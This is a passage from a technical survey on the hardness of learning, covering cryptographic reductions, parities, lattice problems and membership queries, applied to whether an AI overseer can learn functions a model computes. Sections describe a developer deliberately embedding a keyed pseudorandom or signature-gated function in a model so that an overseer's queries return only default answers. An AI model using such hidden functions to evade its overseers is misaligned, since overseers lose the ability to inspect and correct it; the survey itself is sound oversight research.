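Anyone can produce labelled examples from a public-key cipher by encrypting a bit with the public key and recording the ciphertext as the input and the bit as its label. The target function is decryption, which is easy to compute with the private key. A learner that predicts the bit for new ciphertexts even slightly better than chance has broken the cipher.

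Kearns and Valiant used this idea to prove that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, or finite automata would break the RSA cipher. Such a learner would also factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and detect quadratic residues, which are squares modulo a given composite number. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) cites the result for automata with only n^ε states.

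RSA decryption raises the ciphertext to a large power, which seems to require a long chain of multiplications. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by including the ciphertext's repeated squares in the input, so that a shallow circuit only has to multiply some of them together. These inputs are far from uniformly random, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the same classes are hard to learn on more ordinary inputs. Kharitonov proved in 1993 that circuits of some constant but unspecified depth are hard to learn on uniform inputs. The proof needs a relatively strong assumption about factoring, because a known algorithm learns constant-depth circuits on uniform inputs in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

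A halfspace is a rule that answers "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. A single halfspace is efficiently learnable. An intersection of halfspaces answers "yes" only when all of them do. As Daniely and Vardi report, Klivans and Sherstov proved that intersections of n^ε halfspaces over n inputs have no efficient learner if the shortest vector problem, a problem about lattices, is hard. For n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is ten halfspaces. The result also applies to neural networks with one hidden layer of n^ε units. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm that learns intersections of two halfspaces on every input distribution, but the lattice result doesn't rule one out.

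### Local pseudorandom generators

Daniely and Vardi start from a kind of generator that Goldreich proposed in 2000. It stretches a secret seed x of n random bits into n^s bits, where s is larger than 1. A public random list gives k seed positions for each output bit, and a fixed rule P maps the seed bits in those positions to the output bit. Their main assumption is that for every s there are a constant k and a rule P for which no polynomial-time algorithm, given the list, can tell the output from random bits with an advantage above one third. This is weaker than the usual assumption in cryptography, which is that any such algorithm has only a negligible advantage.

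In the proof, the seed defines the unknown function and the public list supplies the inputs. Each output bit is a label, and its input encodes the bit's k positions as k blocks of n bits, each with a 0 at the chosen position and 1s everywhere else. If the string came from the generator, every label equals P applied to the seed bits at the k positions. A DNF formula, which is an OR of AND-clauses, can compute this rule with at most 2^k clauses, one for each pattern of k bits to which P assigns a 1. To check that the seed bit at a chosen position is 1, for example, a clause requires that block to have a 1 at every position where the seed is 0. The block's only 0 must then be at a position where the seed is 1.

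A learner for DNF formulas can therefore distinguish the generator's output from a random string when it is trained on part of the data and tested on the rest. The learned rule makes few errors if the string came from the generator and is wrong about half the time if it was random. Similar constructions give hardness results for several other classes.

| Class of functions | Input distribution | What no efficient learner can achieve |
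|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas, intersections of halfspaces and one-hidden-layer networks, with any number of parts that grows with n | Arbitrary, on bit strings | Small error |
| Three-layer networks with n^ε hidden units | Gaussian | Small error |
| Depth-3 circuits of size n^ε | Uniform bits | Beating chance by any fixed margin |
| Finite automata with n^ε states | Uniform bits | Beating chance by 1/n^c, for any fixed c |

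The result in the last row answers a question that Pitt posed in 1989. Daniely and Vardi also get bounds for a fixed number of halfspaces from a stronger assumption, Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture about the security of one particular rule P. This rule, XOR-MAJ, combines the parity of some of the seed bits with the majority vote of the others. If the conjecture holds, learning intersections of k halfspaces takes time at least proportional to n^(k/11). This lower bound is only proportional to n for 11 halfspaces, and it takes 110 halfspaces to reach n^10.

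The constants in the main results are large as well. For a generator that stretches n bits to n², the same conjecture requires a rule with at least 83 input bits, and a DNF formula for it may need up to 2^83 clauses, or about 10^25. This number is a constant in the theorem, so any clause count that grows with n eventually exceeds it. The theorem therefore has little bearing on formulas of practical size.

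Applebaum and Lovett showed that rules like XOR-MAJ resist two broad types of attack, which included every attack known when Daniely and Vardi wrote. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) constructs special lists of positions for which XOR-MAJ is insecure, even though the lists have the expansion property that theorists had hoped would ensure security. This attack doesn't apply to the random lists that the learning results assume.

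### Networks with two hidden layers and no noise

LWE labels are noisy, whereas a trained network usually gives the same output for the same input. Chen and colleagues therefore use learning with rounding (LWR), in which a fixed rounding step hides the secret w. LWR rescales w·x modulo q to the range from 0 to p, for some p smaller than q, and rounds the result to a whole number. With q = 100 and p = 10, the label is 6 whether w·x modulo q is 58 or 62. Cryptographers assume that these labels look random to anyone who does not know w.

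The inputs in LWR are whole numbers, but theorists usually study networks on Gaussian inputs. Daniely and Vardi had found a way to convert discrete examples into Gaussian ones. Given an example with bits x and label y, they draw the size of a Gaussian number at random for each bit and make it positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. The new input z is exactly Gaussian, and its signs reveal x. Networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, compute continuous functions, so they can't jump at zero as the sign does. Daniely and Vardi's networks use a steep slope instead, and a second group of units makes the network output 0 when any coordinate of z is on the slope. Anyone can compute the new label from y and z without knowing the secret, so a learner for these networks can be used to learn the original function.

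That conversion adds two layers. Chen and colleagues add only one for functions that depend on the input only through a number with few possible values, as LWR functions do. They prove that an efficient learner for noiseless ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs would solve LWR with polynomial q in quasi-polynomial time. The theorem applies to learners that reach a squared error of 1/poly(d), where d is the input dimension, so it doesn't rule out efficient learners that are less accurate. They also prove a bound against all statistical queries for the same networks, the first for ReLU networks with noiseless real-valued outputs.

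LWR is not known to be as hard as LWE in the form the theorem needs. The best reduction that Chen and colleagues cite requires q to be at least about m·B·p, where m is the number of examples and B is the largest error. If q is one million and both B and p are 10, the reduction covers 10,000 examples, up to a constant factor. A learner may use any polynomial number of examples, so for any fixed polynomial q, some learners use more examples than the reduction covers. Cryptographers conjecture that LWR is still hard for these learners. The evidence includes a reduction from a less common variant of LWE with uniformly distributed errors.

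*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard. Without noise, Chen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that works for all such networks, and of no proof that none exists. An earlier algorithm learns ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in d if the number of units stays fixed and the units have no constant offsets. That guarantee doesn't cover the hard networks of Chen and colleagues, in which the number of units grows as a power of d.

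### NP-hardness and the amount of data

It would be better to assume only that NP contains hard problems. The graph-colouring argument needs only that assumption, but it applies only to learners that must output a rule of a prescribed form. Without that restriction, a learner can return any efficient program, and it is difficult to extract the solution of an NP-hard problem from an arbitrary program. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that a proof, by certain standard methods, that learning some class of small circuits is NP-hard would imply the collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP. Most theorists think that collapse is unlikely.

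Blanc and colleagues get around this barrier by limiting the number of examples. For each logical formula φ with n variables, they take the first assignment of the variables that makes φ true and encode it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the assignment can be recovered even if a small share of the bits are wrong. They then define a function f_φ whose input is a formula and a position. If the formula is φ, the function returns the bit of the encoded assignment at that position. Otherwise it returns 0.

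This class has VC dimension 1. One example that mentions φ identifies the formula, and a learner with unlimited computation can then find the assignment. With a number of examples proportional to n, an efficient learner can read most of the code from the labels. But an efficient learner that needed only a few examples could be used to solve the formula. Suppose it needs 20. Someone who wants to satisfy φ doesn't know the labels, but they can try all of the roughly one million possible labelings, run the learner on each, decode the rule it returns, and check whether the resulting assignment makes φ true. The number of attempts stays polynomial as long as the number of examples grows no faster than log n. Therefore, unless RP = NP, a learner with that few examples needs more than polynomial time.

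For an overseer, this is a weaker obstacle than a pseudorandom function, because enough extra data removes it. But the assumption it requires is close to the weakest possible. Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP = NP, almost every commonly studied class has an efficient learner that uses about as many examples as its VC dimension requires. Blanc and colleagues prove the converse, so whether RP equals NP can be restated as a question about learning.

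They also derived a sharper tradeoff from the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under the original ETH, 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses each contain at most three variables, takes 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. The randomised version extends this to algorithms that flip coins. If it holds, a learner with fewer than δn examples, for some constant δ, would need exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 and run in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. This removes the basis for the sharper tradeoff but does not affect the result based on RP ≠ NP.

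Replacing ETH with an older, weaker assumption changes little. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990 rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε > 0, where n is the length of the formula. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they do not refute it. With a randomised form of SH, the general theorem of Blanc and colleagues still implies that a learner with about n^(1−ε) examples needs time exponential in about n^(1−ε). The new algorithms also have no practical effect on solving formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's approach gains nothing on general 3SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

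### The assumptions in December 2026

If an assumption turns out to be false, a theorem based on it no longer shows that a class is hard to learn. The class may still be hard, and for several classes, hardness follows from more than one assumption. Intersections of n^ε halfspaces, for example, are hard to learn if any one of three assumptions holds: the shortest vector problem is hard, local pseudorandom generators exist, or no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas have no solution.

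None of the learning theorems above uses the 3SUM hypothesis or the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, so they would still hold if either or both were refuted. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Under the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Both hypotheses concern which polynomial running time is best possible, while the learning theorems rule out any polynomial running time.

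Progress on noisy parities has been limited to low noise. Bangachev studies a sparse version of the problem. With n = 10,000, parities of five bits and a noise rate of 0.1 per cent, earlier efficient algorithms needed roughly 10^8 examples to tell the data from random, and Bangachev's needs roughly 10^7, ignoring constant factors. These methods look for a set of examples whose inputs cancel when added mod 2, so that the sum of their labels contains only noise. They work only if the noise is rare enough for that sum to stay predictable, so they don't work for LPN with a fixed noise rate, the usual assumption in learning theory.

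For LWE, the new algorithms exploit small errors. If every error is 0 or 1, each example satisfies

(b − a·s)(b − a·s − 1) = 0 (mod q).

This is a quadratic equation in the entries of s. Arora and Ge's method treats each product of two entries as a separate unknown and solves the resulting linear equations. For n = 1,000 there are about 500,000 unknowns, so the method needs at least that many examples. Kothari, Metger and colleagues prove in *Exponential quantum speedup for F_3^n-Subset-Sum?* (2026) that, for a fixed prime q, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with any fixed fraction of n² examples, however small. With fewer examples, the running time rises gradually towards exponential. The same idea breaks LWR if q is prime and the ratio q/p stays fixed, because each rounded value then has only a few possible original values. Chen and colleagues' assumption is therefore plausible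 only when that ratio grows with n.

Lin and Vasudevan allow somewhat larger errors, as long as the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Their algorithm takes about 2^(n/(2 ln ln q)) steps and needs only slightly more than n examples, where earlier proofs required on the order of n log n. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, obtain similar running times for growing versions of all seven lattice systems that reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. They state that their results don't establish any loss of security at the sizes used in practice. The speedup grows very slowly, since ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.6 for n = 1,000,000.

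These algorithms do not undermine the learning theorems. The standard reduction from worst-case lattice problems to LWE uses errors of at least about √n, which are too large for the algorithms to handle. The new methods do apply to some forms of LWR with a small rounding step, but they are far slower than quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are all that Chen and colleagues need LWR to resist.

A larger change came in November 2026, when Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices in quasi-polynomial time, including the Ring-LWE and Module-LWE versions of LWE. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes keys smaller and computation faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, assessed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of structured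 components, the running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component. NIST's standards keep n at 256 and add components for higher security, and the attack scales poorly as components are added. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

The theorems of Klivans and Sherstov and of Chen and colleagues use lattice problems without this structure, so the attack doesn't affect them. A theorem that relied on Ring-LWE or Module-LWE would now hold only against classical learners, at least where the number of components is fixed. Theorems based on factoring already have this limit, because a large quantum computer could factor efficiently.

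Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, though it is only the result of an unsuccessful search. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in, which would make such reports easier to evaluate.

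On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about other weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies have not named the systems or mathematical problems involved, so outsiders cannot yet tell which learning theorems, if any, the findings weaken.

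## How a model can hold a function its overseer cannot learn

The hardness theorems apply to every efficient learning algorithm, including neural network training. If no efficient algorithm can learn typical members of a class from certain data, a model trained on those data has not learned them either. If the model did learn a function, an overseer with the same data could learn it by running the same training. According to this symmetry objection, the theorems need not worry an overseer, because the model cannot learn the functions they show the overseer cannot learn.

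The objection is strongest for functions built from cryptography. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. Their measure is the length of the program that, among all those that run within the time limit, minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. They prove that this length stays almost constant for the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, however long the output is. A polynomial-time training run would extract almost no structure from such data to store in a model's weights.

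The objection is weaker for statistical query (SQ) bounds. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that no theorem extends these bounds to ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They describe a problem for which the bounds predict that learning should take a number of examples polynomial in the dimension d, while SGD needs only about log d. A model may therefore have learned a function that looks hard by the SQ standard. But the overseer could run SGD too, so this alone does not give the model an advantage over the overseer.

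Repeating the training run would only give the overseer a second network that computes the same function and is just as hard to read. The overseer could compare the two networks' answers on a suspect input, but it would have no explanation of either. The objection also assumes that the overseer can match the computing power and data used to train the model, and that the model got its function from data.

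### A larger budget

Two learners can both count as efficient even when one has thousands of times the computing time of the other, so the first can learn some functions that the second cannot. There are 161,700 ways to choose a secret set of 3 positions from 100 bits, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. An overseer that can only just search all the 3-sparse parities would therefore need about 7,400 times the computing time to search all the 6-sparse ones. With 1,000 bits, 7,400 times the computing time raises the limit only from 3 positions to 4. With 100 bits, even a trillion times the computing time raises it only from 3 to 14.

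These counts are a fair guide to what a model can learn only if training takes about as much computation as a search. Barak and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks on random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with secret sets of 2, 3 or 4 positions and fresh examples at every step. Their 15 main set-ups ranged from two-layer networks with up to 1,000 hidden units to single neurons with a wave-shaped response. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and tried three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The largest case had 27,405 possible secret sets. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

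In most set-ups, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did, which suggests that training was not searching blindly. Barak and colleagues explain the delay with a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. The average gradient for each weight is a correlation between a parity and the majority vote of the bits. That parity has k − 1 positions if the weight's own position is in the secret set S, and k + 1 if it is not. Majority votes correlate less with larger parities. With 31 bits and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0025 in size for positions in S and 0.0003 for the rest, and a few million examples are enough to detect the difference reliably. The weights for S therefore diverge from the others well before accuracy improves.

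In general, this method needs about n^(k−1) examples for k positions out of n. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient can train two-layer networks with about this many examples, which matches the SQ bound. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks also need at least about n^(k−1) gradient steps when they use each example once. The training required by these methods therefore grows with each added position, much as the work of a search does. In the 2022 experiments, the training required for longer strings grew even faster than results on short ones suggested.

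A bigger network can only partly substitute for training time. Barak and colleagues trained networks with up to three million hidden units, and the number of steps levelled off instead of falling in proportion to network size. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that a wider network can also learn from fewer examples, because each extra neuron is another random start and a few happen to pick out the secret positions from less data. A developer with a wide network might therefore learn a sparse parity from a data set that is too small for the overseer's narrower one.

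Extra compute helps much more with functions for which the number of learning steps grows slowly with input length. If learning takes n² steps for inputs of length n, 7,400 times as much compute allows inputs 86 times as long. So most of the additional functions a model can learn with more compute are likely to be ones that theorists class as efficiently learnable, which the hardness theorems don't cover.

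### Better data and an easier order

A function that is hard to learn from one set of inputs may be easy to learn from another. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that a class of functions can be learnable from some training distribution but unlearnable when training and test inputs follow the same distribution. Parities show how this can happen. With bits and labels again written as +1 and −1, suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.98, so its average is 0.96. The average of the label times bit i is then 0.96^(k−1) if i is in S and 0.96^(k+1) if it isn't. For k = 25, these averages are about 0.375 and 0.346, and tens of thousands of examples are enough to tell them apart. On uniformly random strings, both averages are zero.

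In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) tried this with a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, which has about 10^14 possible secret sets. They trained a two-layer network on an equal mixture of biased and uniform strings, with up to 5 per cent of the labels flipped. The network learned to compute the parity on uniform strings. Networks trained only on uniform strings, or only on biased ones, did not. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that a simple algorithm can learn any noisy parity from a similar mixture in about n³ steps.

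The mixture doesn't depend on S, so the trainer can prepare the inputs without knowing the secret. But the trainer still needs a source of correct labels for these unusual strings, and an overseer with the same source would benefit just as much. Medvedev and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no training distribution chosen without knowledge of the target makes all small circuits efficiently learnable.

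Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determines whether a network can learn a function in a given number of steps. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) study data that mix sparse and dense inputs. They prove that in some cases a two-layer network learns a parity of many bits if it sees the sparse inputs first. With the same examples in random order, no fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, learns it by noisy gradient descent in the same number of steps.

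The labels can also reveal a hard function in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, study functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k.

A staircase function is a weighted sum of parities, with limits on the size of the coefficients, in which every parity of two or more positions has another term that uses all but one of those positions. As in the earlier example with three hidden directions, each term a network finds makes the next one easier to find. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network trained one layer at a time can learn such functions in polynomial time. In their experiment, a five-layer network learned the ten-step staircase on 30 bits almost perfectly, learning the shorter terms first. The same network with the same settings learned nothing when the target was the ten-bit parity alone.

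A model trained on the staircase has therefore learned a parity that the same training could not learn from the parity's labels alone. An overseer that sees only labels for the longest term has this harder problem, but one that sees the full sums can learn the parity the same way the model did. An overseer using a different algorithm might do better than the model. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks fail on some staircases whose lower steps are missing, although a query algorithm can learn them by starting from the longest term and working down.

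### A function put there on purpose

A developer who holds a secret key can write a small program that computes a pseudorandom function and convert the program into network weights. The model never learns the function from data, so the symmetry objection doesn't apply. An overseer without the key can't learn the function from examples unless the underlying cryptography fails.

Someone who knows a function may also be able to train a network to compute it. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to compute the parity of 12 secret bits in a 25-bit string, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Training on the strings and labels alone failed. Training succeeded when the input at first included the parities of the first one, two, three and more secret bits as hints, and the trainer then removed the hints one at a time. The final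 network computed the parity from the string alone, with no visible intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues note that the values inside a circuit for any computable function could serve as hints, though they tested hints only on parities.

A function taught this way may be less reliable than the step-by-step procedure behind it. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add 15 to 25 numbers modulo a small number. The transformers wrote out every running total at first and none later. Many of the resulting models were accurate on ordinary sequences but much less accurate on sequences whose sums were unusually distributed. The models that still wrote out their steps lost little or no accuracy on those sequences.

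In principle, a trainer could hide the function in the choice of inputs. Medvedev and colleagues prove that for any function with a small circuit, some training distribution encodes a description of the circuit, and SGD on a specially built network can decode that description while ignoring the labels. They call this "cheating" and leave open whether an ordinary network could learn every such function from suitably chosen inputs.

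### Computation or learned facts

Researchers who study how to oversee stronger systems often assume that those systems' advantage is computational. Lechner and colleagues recount that the first paper on debate, from 2018, assumed that people can solve only problems in P, while an AI system can solve PSPACE-complete ones. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

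Lechner and colleagues think an AI system's main advantage is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned. They doubt that any AI system will solve worst-case NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, because of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer, or at most a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any machine that could physically exist. They give AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that only seems to solve such problems. It has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

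This is a good argument against expecting a model to solve PSPACE-complete problems, but computation still matters. The thesis treats two machines as equals if one is only polynomially slower than the other, yet a person with an hour to check an answer is at a large disadvantage to a model that is polynomially faster.

Some learned facts are also the product of computation. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from the rules of each game and from playing against itself. By the classical theory of information, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method already determine the result. Yet it plays better than any person. They argue that computation can create new information for an observer with limited computing time. Tsilivis and colleagues similarly describe the related program AlphaGo Zero as a network whose weights store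 the results of a computationally intensive search.

The overseer would need different things to catch up in these two cases. Given the rules of a game and enough computing time, it could rediscover what AlphaZero learned. For facts that came from laboratory measurements, it would need the measurements, and more computing time would be a poor substitute.

### Which hardness results apply

| Source of the model's advantage | What the overseer lacks | Results that limit the overseer |
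|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Computing time | Bounds on the number of steps or examples at a given size, such as n^(k−1) for sparse parities |
| Better data or an easier order | Informative inputs, labels or hints | SQ bounds and the hardness of noisy parities, for as long as the overseer has only uniformly random examples |
| A function put there on purpose | The key or the design | Cryptographic hardness, whatever method the overseer uses to learn from examples |
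| Facts learned from the world | Observations | Bounds on the amount of data, such as those based on VC dimension |

The cryptographic theorems are most relevant to a function that a developer deliberately put in the model, because they assume a randomly chosen key and a developer can choose one at random. They are much less relevant to a function the model learned from ordinary data, since the training run shows that it can feasibly be learned. An overseer trying to learn such a function is more likely to lack the compute or the data.

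## Learning from the model's answers and working

The lower bounds for parities apply to an overseer that receives random examples or averages over them. An overseer that can question the model picks its own inputs, so it can find the secret set S of a parity on 100 bits with 100 questions, one for each string that contains a single 1. Learning theorists call such questions membership queries.

This simple method fails if the model departs from the parity on those strings. Suppose the model follows the parity on 90 per cent of all strings and the exceptions can lie anywhere. Repeating a question the model gets wrong produces the same wrong answer. The overseer can instead draw a random string r and ask about r and the string that differs from r only in bit i. Each string is uniformly random on its own, so the model follows the parity on both with a probability of at least 80 per cent. When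 it does, the two answers differ exactly when i is in S. With 43 random choices of r and a majority vote for each position, the overseer gets all 100 positions right with a probability above 99 per cent. Each r takes 101 questions, so the total is 4,343.

### Searching for large Fourier coefficients

Pairs of questions can mislead the overseer once the exceptions exceed a quarter of all strings. In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published a method that works whenever the model follows some parity on noticeably more than half of all strings. They needed it for a proof in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour later turned it into a learning algorithm.

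If we write bits and answers as +1 and −1, the correlation c_S between the model's function f and the parity χ_S is a Fourier coefficient of f. A model that agrees with χ_S on 55 per cent of strings has c_S = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients add to 1, so at most 100 parities can have a coefficient with an absolute value of at least 0.1. The overseer has to find them among 2^100 candidates.

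The search settles one position at a time. After j positions, each branch of the search corresponds to a set A of positions among the first j, and it contains every parity that agrees with A there. The weight W(A) of a branch is the sum of c_S² over the parities in it. The overseer can estimate this weight without knowing any of the coefficients, because

W(A) = E[f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_A(y) χ_A(y′)],

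where y and y′ are independent random settings of the first j bits and z is a random setting of the rest. Averaging over y and y′ removes every parity outside the branch, and the shared ending z turns what is left into a sum of squares. Random examples almost never contain such pairs. At j = 30, two random 100-bit strings have the same last 70 bits with a probability of 2^−70.

The overseer drops branches with too little weight and splits each of the others in two, according to whether the next position is in the set. Because the weights at each level add up to 1, few branches survive. To find every coefficient of at least 0.1, the overseer can estimate weights to within 0.0025 and keep the branches whose estimates reach 0.0075, which leaves at most 200 per level. All the branches at one level can use the same set of about five million pairs of questions, so the search takes about a billion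 questions. A program can ask that many, and the number grows only polynomially with the length of the strings.

Kushilevitz and Mansour applied the search to decision trees, which check one bit at a time until they reach a leaf with an answer. In a tree with m leaves, the sizes of the Fourier coefficients add up to at most m. Each leaf contributes at most 1, because the function marking the inputs that reach a leaf after d bits is a sum of 2^d parities, each with a coefficient of size 2^−d. If the overseer finds all the coefficients of size ε/m or more and ignores the rest, the squares of the ignored ones add up to at most (ε/m) × m = ε. The overseer can then add up the parities it found, weighted by their coefficients. The sign of this sum disagrees with the tree on at most a share ε of inputs, apart from estimation errors. For a tree with 10 leaves and an error of 10 per cent, the threshold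 is 0.01 and the sum has at most 1,000 terms.

Statistical query bounds show that trees with n nodes can't be learned efficiently from averages, so choosing the inputs makes a real difference here. However, the overseer gets a weighted vote of parities instead of a tree, and the guarantee covers only uniformly random inputs. In 1994 Jackson combined the same search with boosting, which merges many weak rules into a strong one, and showed that queries also make DNF formulas learnable on uniformly random inputs.

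### Recovering a network from its outputs

Each answer reveals more when the network returns real numbers. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for copying any ReLU network with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs. No efficient method is known for doing this from random examples. Each hidden unit switches on at a boundary, so if the overseer moves the input along a straight line, the output consists of straight pieces, and its slope changes where the line crosses a unit's boundary. Small steps in several directions around that point reveal the unit's weights. Attackers have used much the same idea to copy publicly available models, using binary search to find the changes in slope.

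Chen and colleagues show how binary search can fail. They combine three units whose outputs cancel everywhere except on an interval of width δ, where they form a small peak. The slope is zero at both ends of the line and almost certainly in the middle too, so comparing slopes doesn't show which half contains the peak. Finding it takes about 1/δ questions. The 2021 algorithm cuts the line into equal intervals and compares the slopes between them. It can miss groups of nearly identical units, but Chen and colleagues prove that a much smaller network can replace such a group. They fit the final copy by linear regression on the units they found.

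The guarantee is for average squared error, which a narrow peak barely affects. An overseer worried about rare inputs could therefore have a copy that is accurate on average but lacks the feature it was looking for. If δ is one millionth, finding the peak takes about a million questions, even when the input is a single number.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives a method for recovering networks exactly, under mild assumptions that exclude special arrangements of the weights. The method also works for many networks with two hidden layers, including most whose first hidden layer is smaller than both the input and the second hidden layer.

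### Where questions stop helping

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn from queries as well as from random examples, and in 1991 Angluin and Kharitonov extended this limit to classes not designed for cryptography. If factoring Blum integers is hard, no efficient learner with queries can learn Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits, or intersections of several finite automata. Angluin had shown in 1987 that a single automaton can be learned efficiently with queries, although by Kearns and Valiant's theorem the same class is hard to learn from random examples alone. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues based their theorem on two hidden layers on learning with rounding. They also proved lower bounds for learning ReLU networks of constant depth with queries.

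Angluin and Kharitonov proved that DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces can be learned efficiently with queries only if they can also be learned efficiently without them. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The proof uses a target function that labels a message only if the input also contains a valid digital signature, and otherwise returns 0. A learner cannot forge signatures, so it gets a 0 whenever it asks about a message that was not in its random examples. Jackson's result doesn't conflict with this, because signed messages are far from uniformly random.

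A developer could deliberately put such a rule into a model. An overseer without the signing key could then question the model indefinitely and see only the default answer.

### Answers from a half-trained model

Distillation means producing a new model, usually a simpler one, from a trained one. The most common way is to train a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the teacher has fully learned a sparse parity, its outputs on random strings are the parity's labels, so the student has to solve the original learning problem.

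*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) tests whether a teacher's earlier versions help a student model learn. The teachers had one hidden layer of 50,000 units and learned the parity of 6 bits out of 100 over 20 million training steps. The students had 100 or 1,000 hidden units. Some students learned only from the finished teacher. Others learned from a sequence of 200 checkpoints (saved versions of the teacher) taken 100,000 steps apart, and these students learned faster.

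A teacher's weights for the secret positions grow before its accuracy improves, so a half-trained teacher's output is correlated with individual secret bits. The full parity has no such correlations. A correlation of 0.05 is clearly detectable after about 10,000 examples. The student can use these correlations to find the positions first and then learn the full parity, much as a network learns a staircase function step by step. An overseer can use this method only if the developer kept the checkpoints and will share them.

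### Labelling the steps

Seeing the working for each answer can help a learner far more than seeing extra answers. For example, a parity of 32 secret bits out of 64 has about 1.8 × 10^18 possible secret sets. If each example also gives the parities of pairs of secret bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer, it has 31 labels. Each label is the parity of two values the learner has already seen, chosen from at most 4,371 pairs. A wrong pair matches the label half the time, so 24 examples are enough to identify all 31 pairs with a probability above 99 per cent. Testing every pair takes a fraction of a second.

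Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that neural networks benefit in the same way. They trained a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to write out such partial parities before the answer. Training succeeds in polynomially many updates when these steps are labelled, but gradient descent on the full data needs exponentially many when they are not.

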